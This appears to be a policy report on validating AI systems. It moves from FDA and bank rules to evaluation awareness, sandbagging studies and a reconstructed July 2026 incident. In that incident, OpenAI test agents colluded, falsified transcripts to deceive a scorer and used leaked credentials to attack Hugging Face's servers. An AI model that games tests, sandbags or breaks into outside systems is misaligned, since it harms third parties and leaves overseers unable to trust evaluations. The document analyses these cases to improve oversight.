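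The FDA's framework was still a draft in January 2026, when the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development. Like the framework, the principles include a clear context of use. Companies do not have to follow either document, but the FDA can refuse a drug if it does not believe the evidence. This gives companies a strong reason to follow both, whereas a bank risks much less by ignoring the OCC's framework.

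### Approving changes to a device in advance

A company may want to retrain the AI in a medical device after the FDA has approved the device, but a significant change normally needs a new review. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another review, as long as the device keeps the same intended use.

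The invented example below is for a program that marks possible tumours on breast scans. It finds 90 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 8 per cent of healthy women.

| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | It may retrain the program to read scans from one new make of scanner |
| Protocol for making them | It will test each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. With 95 per cent confidence, the new version must find at least 87 per cent of cancers and flag no more than 9 per cent of healthy women |
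| Assessment of the effects | Retraining could make the program worse on older scanners, so it must pass the same test on those |

Suppose the company tests a new version on 800 women with cancer and 8,000 without it, all scanned on the new machines. The new version finds 720 of the cancers, or 90 per cent. The margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably at least 87.9 per cent. It also flags 640 of the women without cancer, or 8 per cent, with a margin of about 0.6 points. It passes both tests. If it also passes on the older scanners, the company can release it, tell users what has changed and keep the records for inspectors.

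With only 200 cancers in the test, the same 90 per cent score would have a margin of about 4.2 points, and the program would fail. This rule gives the company a reason to collect enough scans. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because a company that tests enough poor versions will eventually get one through by luck.

The plan would not let the company use the program to decide which women don't need a radiologist. That would be a new use, with different consequences when the program misses a cancer, and it would need a new review.

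A frontier developer could use a similar plan for some changes, such as a stricter filter or a cheaper version of the same model. The developer and an assessor would agree in advance on which dangerous abilities to test and what result would stop the release. This would partly settle when a changed model needs a new approval. But the tumour plan works because everyone knows what the retraining is for and what harm it could do. Further training of a general model may add an ability that nobody thought to put in the plan.

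### Generative AI in medical devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Generative AI has been much harder for the agency to accommodate. Its digital health advisers devoted their first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI. FDA staff explained that a generative device may answer the same question differently each time and may stray beyond its intended use. Its maker may also have built it on another company's model, which the maker cannot fully examine and which may change.

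The advisers met again in November 2025 to discuss chatbots for mental health. By then, the FDA had neither authorised nor ruled out any generative AI device for that purpose. A company could apply, but it would have to show that its chatbot was safe for a particular group of patients.

Many people ask general chatbots about their health, but the FDA usually decides whether software is a medical device by looking at what its maker intends it for, as shown by advertising and other claims. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A small company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may therefore need the FDA's permission, while a company with a general chatbot and hundreds of millions of users can avoid scrutiny by claiming less for its product, even if some of them use it as a therapist.

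### Stated uses and open-ended ones

These cases suggest that validation works when someone can state what an AI system is for and how much error is acceptable. Validation is much harder when people can use one model for almost anything.

| | Tumour detector | Bank chatbot | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Mark possible tumours on breast scans | Answer questions about the bank's accounts | Do what the user asks, with the tools available |
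| What counts as an error | A missed cancer or a false alarm | An answer that contradicts the bank's terms, or advice it should not give | It depends on the task |
| How to find errors | Biopsies and later diagnoses | Compare answers with the bank's price list and rules | Often only by seeing the effects of what it did |
| What testing may miss | Scanners and patients unlike those in the test | Questions nobody expected | Whole kinds of task |

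The detector is hard to validate, but the remaining problems are familiar. It may do worse at a hospital with different patients, so someone has to test it there and monitor its results.

The bank chatbot is an intermediate case. A validator can randomly sample conversations about fees and count the wrong answers. Companies have good reason to do so. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about refunds on fares for bereaved travellers. The error was easy to identify because the airline's actual policy was on the same website.

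But customers can type anything. One may ask which shares to buy, and another may try to trick the chatbot into revealing someone else's balance. The bank can reduce this problem by limiting what the chatbot can do. If the chatbot cannot see other customers' accounts, no trick will make it reveal their balances, so the validator can check the chatbot's access instead of trying every possible trick.

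Even a narrow use of AI needs a careful definition. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, has drafted twelve practices for banks that adopt AI. The vendor Certavixx Technologies warned in a comment on the draft that the practices apply to "AI use cases", a term that banks will interpret very differently. One bank might treat all of customer service as a single use, while another treats complaints and loan questions separately. The first bank could report a good average even if its chatbot gave terrible answers about loans.

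A general agent is hardest to validate because nobody can list its tasks. An agent that takes five steps, choosing from ten tools at each, can use them in 100,000 different sequences (10^5), before counting what it does with each tool. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, that the user chooses the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it. The agent may therefore do something its user neither wanted nor expected, and any explanation it gives may not be the real reason.

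A bank can make a general agent more like a product with a stated use by restricting what it can do. For example, it might let the agent pay only invoices from approved suppliers, up to $500 each. An examiner could then count the wrong payments, and the bank could lose at most $500 on each one. This is why it makes sense for the OCC to emphasize what an agent can do and how much harm it could cause.

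But the bank controls only its own use of a model. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know most about their models' weaknesses, while users know most about how the models will be used, so nobody has complete information. They argue that regulation should also reach the other companies in the supply chain. American bank regulators may already be able to start doing this. A 1962 law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and in 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. It is uncertain whether the law covers a developer that sells a bank access to a model. Even if it does, examiners would check for dangers to banks, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

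A frontier developer cannot list everything its model is for, and any limits it sets will not bind people who download published weights. It can still answer questions about particular dangers, as the FDA's first step requires. "Can this model break into a typical company's network without human help?" is a much better question than "Is this model safe?", which is too vague to test, because an assessor can choose the networks, define a break-in and set a result that would stop the release. A list of such specific questions would give a regulator a starting point, though it could not cover dangers that nobody had thought of.

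### Whether the bank exclusion was really deregulation

The agencies may have left generative AI out of SR 26-2 because they wanted to regulate banks less, rather than because the technology was hard to validate. There is good evidence for this in the OCC's April news release (2026), which linked the new guidance to its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden". Banks had also been asking for relief. PYMNTS reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, complained that examiners applied outdated expectations and discouraged responsible uses of AI.

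Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, shares some of these concerns. In November 2024 she said that customers would suffer if regulators were not receptive to banks' use of AI (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Bowman*, 2024). In July 2026 she favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). The agencies were also narrowing the grounds on which examiners can criticise a bank, whether or not it uses AI.

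But a wish to deregulate does not explain why the agencies excluded generative AI in particular, since they kept ordinary credit models in the guidance and banks had complained about the rules for those too. The exclusion also spared banks very little, because examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for failing to follow SR 26-2. And banks may not have wanted it. The Consumer Bankers Association had told the White House that it wanted a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect (CBA, 2025), and the exclusion left banks with less certainty about that.

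Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes seriously the agencies' explanation that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to deal with its risks. FDA staff described similar problems with generative AI devices in November 2024, before the present administration took office, which supports the point that such guidance is hard to write.

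The technology explains why the agencies treated generative AI separately, but deregulation better explains why they have not replaced the old framework with anything enforceable. American Banker's article makes much the same distinction, accepting that the old framework did not fit but objecting to its removal without a replacement. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. Canada should provide better evidence after May 2027, when its supervisor can begin holding banks to a model-risk guideline that covers generative AI.

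## Capabilities that tests do not yet measure reliably

Canada's banking supervisor can require a bank to test its chatbot, but it cannot make the bank use a reliable test if none exists. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can predict the most dangerous abilities of a new frontier model. They also cannot always tell whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or just did not show it.

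### Sudden jumps in ability

An emergent capability is an ability that appears in a model without anyone designing it in or reliably predicting it from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. In one, models did simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training took about 2 × 10^22 computing operations, then did much better than chance. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at about 10^23.

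In another test, models had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of similar design, using about eight times as much computation, and it did better than guessing. A regulator that had accepted the developers' explanation would have expected larger models of this kind to keep failing.

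*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
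|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising *p*, the model's chance of success at each step, from 0.8 to 0.95 is an improvement of only about a fifth, but it raises the chance of completing the whole attack from 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who recorded only complete attacks would see a sudden jump, even if the model had improved steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they asked many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. In a large public collection of tests, they also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a partly correct answer.

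Wei and colleagues had already warned that such scoring can hide gradual progress, though they doubted that this fully explained sudden jumps in ability. At least one kind of jump remains when the scoring changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages that process text. Because the puzzle is artificial, it does not show how common such jumps are.

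The dispute matters less to a regulator than it seems. An attack fails if any one of its ten steps fails, so the danger jumps however the underlying skill develops. But if the skill grows smoothly, testers can track it. In the example, a model with *p* = 0.5 would have about an 82 per cent chance of failing every one of 200 attempts at the full attack, and a tester might report that it lacked the ability. A record of the separate steps would show that it was already succeeding at half of them.

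### How well anyone can predict the next model

Developers can predict quite accurately how much better a model will get at guessing the next fragment of text as they add computing power, but it is much harder to predict what the model will then be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed data from an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others it jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend.

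The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in another. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make prediction more reliable, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described prediction as a challenge in January. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tried on some of the hardest tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. These tasks are closer than common-sense quizzes to the abilities that worry regulators.

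Post-training adds to the uncertainty because it can draw out abilities that a model has but does not show. Models trained with similar amounts of computing can thus perform very differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper end of what models with a given amount of computing achieve, instead of forecasting one score. This is more useful to a safety regulator, who needs to know the most that a new model might do. The upper end may still rise when someone finds a better way to train or use the models.

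### When testers get too little out of a model

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do during a test. Wei and colleagues report that "chain of thought" prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helped with mathematical problems only once training reached about 10^23 operations. A tester who tried it on small models would have concluded that it was useless, and one who had never heard of it would have underestimated the large models.

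In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of enhancing a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and small amounts of extra training. Most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. These techniques usually cost very little compared with training the model. A low score can therefore become out of date even if the model does not change, because its users learn to use it better.

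Test results also depend on how long evaluators have with a model. Outside evaluators have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a model's release. A team with a few days may spend most of them repairing its software, and will then report what the model did with poor tools.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real uses of AI and asking which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older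 models.

This measurement has its own elicitation problem, because the questions that an earlier team had chosen to suit one OpenAI model understated other models' awareness by up to 0.08. The models also rated real conversations as less test-like when Anthropic's Claude had written the AI's side than when an OpenAI or Google model had. Which model had written the AI's side explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none.

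A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested otherwise. Researchers look for unprompted awareness in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models hardly ever mentioned it in a different set of tests. Both results are minimums for how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

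Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding them made it less common. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes behaved worse. Other researchers have found effects that differ in size and direction from model to model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested.

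These results do not necessarily conflict, since the teams studied different models and different kinds of misbehaviour. But they mean that a regulator cannot correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was safe because the model seemed to recognise the tests. This was sensible because good behaviour in those tests would have been weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users.

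### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could follow an instruction to fail questions about dangerous knowledge while answering other questions normally. The study did not show that models would do this without being told to.

Later that year, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. It got 99 per cent of them right, but only 34 per cent after reading a document saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its ability to multiply. Nobody had told it to do badly. But the researchers had given it the incentive, so the result does not show how often models underperform in this way in ordinary tests.

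*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) comes from reading models' written reasoning. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people cannot read. Testers would then lose their best way of telling whether a model lacks an ability or is sandbagging.

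Testers can also check for hidden abilities by training the model further. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that showed an ability only when the user gave a password. Training these models on a few good answers was often enough to restore the ability without the password. Testers need permission to retrain the model and good answers to train it on. The method is least useful for abilities beyond the testers' own.

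### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and let many agents work for days to see the most they could do.

OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these were impossible because the flaw in the program did not let anyone reach the code. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass.

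METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct how agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately began communicating. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help in a shared store of software packages. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

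The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. Submitting those codes would have earned them full marks, but they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they tried to deceive it. Some agents gave up their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though METR found only small trials of the technique.

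On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, looking for clues about the scoring. About 700 joined the attack, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Many of the most active agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

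OpenAI's technical report shows how many warnings came before the company understood what was happening.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission during training | The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not grasp the importance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
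| 4–5 July | The package store fails under the agents' traffic, and investigators find that agents had taken control of it | Staff replaced the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detects more unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

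Nearly eight weeks passed between the first of these warnings and the last.

Testing only finished models would have missed much of this. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no test before release would have covered it. OpenAI's later review found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed the systems around them during training, which had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the place that held the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program and received a good score.

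The test settings also affected the results. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software its customers use. Suppose a model attacks them in 10 per cent of research runs but 0.1 per cent of runs with the customer's version. Someone who tested the customer's version 500 times would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no attacks. A tester who ran one agent at a time would also have missed the agents' cooperation, which METR thinks let them do things none could have done alone.

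The account of training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour and the company's response to it. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did much of METR's analysis. METR noticed no lies in the agents' work but was not confident that it would have caught any.

### Why this is harder than testing a drug or a bank

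One of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for approval is that risks be measurable. The argument that frontier models fall further short of this condition than drugs or banks do depends on three premises.

**Nobody can list all the possible harms of a general model.** A drug can have unexpected effects, but it acts on a human body, and companies routinely check the liver and heart because earlier drugs damaged them. A bank's failures end in losses or a shortage of cash. A general model can cause harm through almost anything people do with computers. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during ExploitGym, and OpenAI created a test for that behavior only afterward.

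**An AI model can behave differently in a test without anyone at its developer intending or noticing it.** Unlike a drug, a bank can also respond to being tested, as JPMorgan did when it replaced the risk model that showed it over its limit. But bankers who mislead an examiner usually know they are doing it, leave emails and witnesses, and may go to prison.

A good test result is much less informative if harmful models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is harmful, and a test detects nine in ten harmful models without ever failing a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful drops to about 1 per cent. But if harmful models recognise the test four times out of five and then behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that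 testers should use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to examine such strategic reasoning before they rely on a test.

**AI abilities change faster than testing methods can be established.** When Li and colleagues published their benchmark in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had already released newer models than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the latest from each company among the main models tested. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, testers have about half as long to learn from each generation.

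Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. If models stayed the same for ten years, testers could gradually discover most of the harms and improve the tests that models can recognise as tests. Instead, testers may understand a model's unexpected behaviour only after its successor is in use. A regulator should therefore trust an AI test that finds no problems less than the FDA trusts a good drug trial. But if a model breaks into a protected network during a test, the regulator can conclude that it has that capability, whatever the test's weaknesses.

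Drug regulation is only a partial precedent for testing AI. It also began without agreed methods, since the detailed rules for controlled studies came eight years after the 1962 law. But the human body did not change in that time, so what researchers learned about testing one drug stayed useful for the next. AI testers can carry over general lessons, such as scoring each step separately, more easily than particular tests.

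The FDA also approves drugs without knowing all their hazards, and about a third of them later turn out to have a new safety problem, so it would be unreasonable to expect AI testers to foresee every hazard. This argument holds when a fault harms only a few people at first and the developer can switch off the model, but it is weak when the model's weights have been published or the first harm is catastrophic.

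Bank supervision offers a better answer, because examiners can judge how a firm manages a risk even when they cannot measure the risk itself. On 27 June, OpenAI's security tools worked, and its staff correctly traced the alert to the evaluation. The failure was in deciding whether to stop. An examiner could have asked beforehand who had the authority to halt a test, and how a warning from a training team would reach the people responsible for security. Neither question requires new science. Good procedures would not reveal an ability that nobody had thought to look for, but they could limit the damage when it appeared.

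### Partial remedies

Safety margins allow for weak elicitation by requiring a developer to act before a model reaches a dangerous level. In the ten-step attack, a developer might set the danger level at 60 per cent success and consider a model safe at 11 per cent. But better tools that raised the success rate of each step from 80 to 95 per cent would bring that model to the danger level. The margin should therefore apply to the separate steps as well as the final score. The figures from Davidson and colleagues give some idea of how large it should be, though nobody knows how much the next technique will improve performance. A margin also does not address the problem of a model that hides its ability.

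Testers can come closer to finding a model's limits by removing its safeguards and giving it more time, as OpenAI did. The attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of doing this with weak barriers. Drug companies start human trials with small doses for a similar reason. An AI developer could begin with short runs and a few agents, then lengthen the runs and add agents only after checking that the barriers had worked.

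Testing during training can catch a habit before it becomes common. The best evidence is OpenAI's review, which found that cheating and improper contact between agents got worse over training runs that had finished before the attack. But OpenAI reviewed these records only after the attack, and somebody has to read test results while there is still time to change the training. Comparing a model with its earlier versions can also show when it started to mention tests, as Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.5 did. Tests during training will not show what customers later build around the model.

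**Interpretability** is the study of a model's internal calculations. Researchers have found signals of evaluation awareness inside openly available models. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The result is promising, but they had created the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar trained model to study awareness that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. With an ordinary frontier model, a tester cannot be sure that the adjustment has removed all awareness of the test, or that it has changed nothing else. Outsiders also need access to the model's internals to use these methods, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

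Repeated assessment is the easiest remedy to adopt. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing again when a model in training passes the previous best scores, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, and when outside researchers find a way to get better performance from existing models. These triggers are more closely tied to the causes of changes in capability than an annual test date would be.

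Rechecking old test results can also help. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had the records, but it learned what to search for only after OpenAI's accident.

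Repeated testing also has to keep up with development. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build a new model and how long it takes to check one. If checking takes longer, a regulator would know that the developer was releasing models, or using them internally, before anyone had finished testing them.
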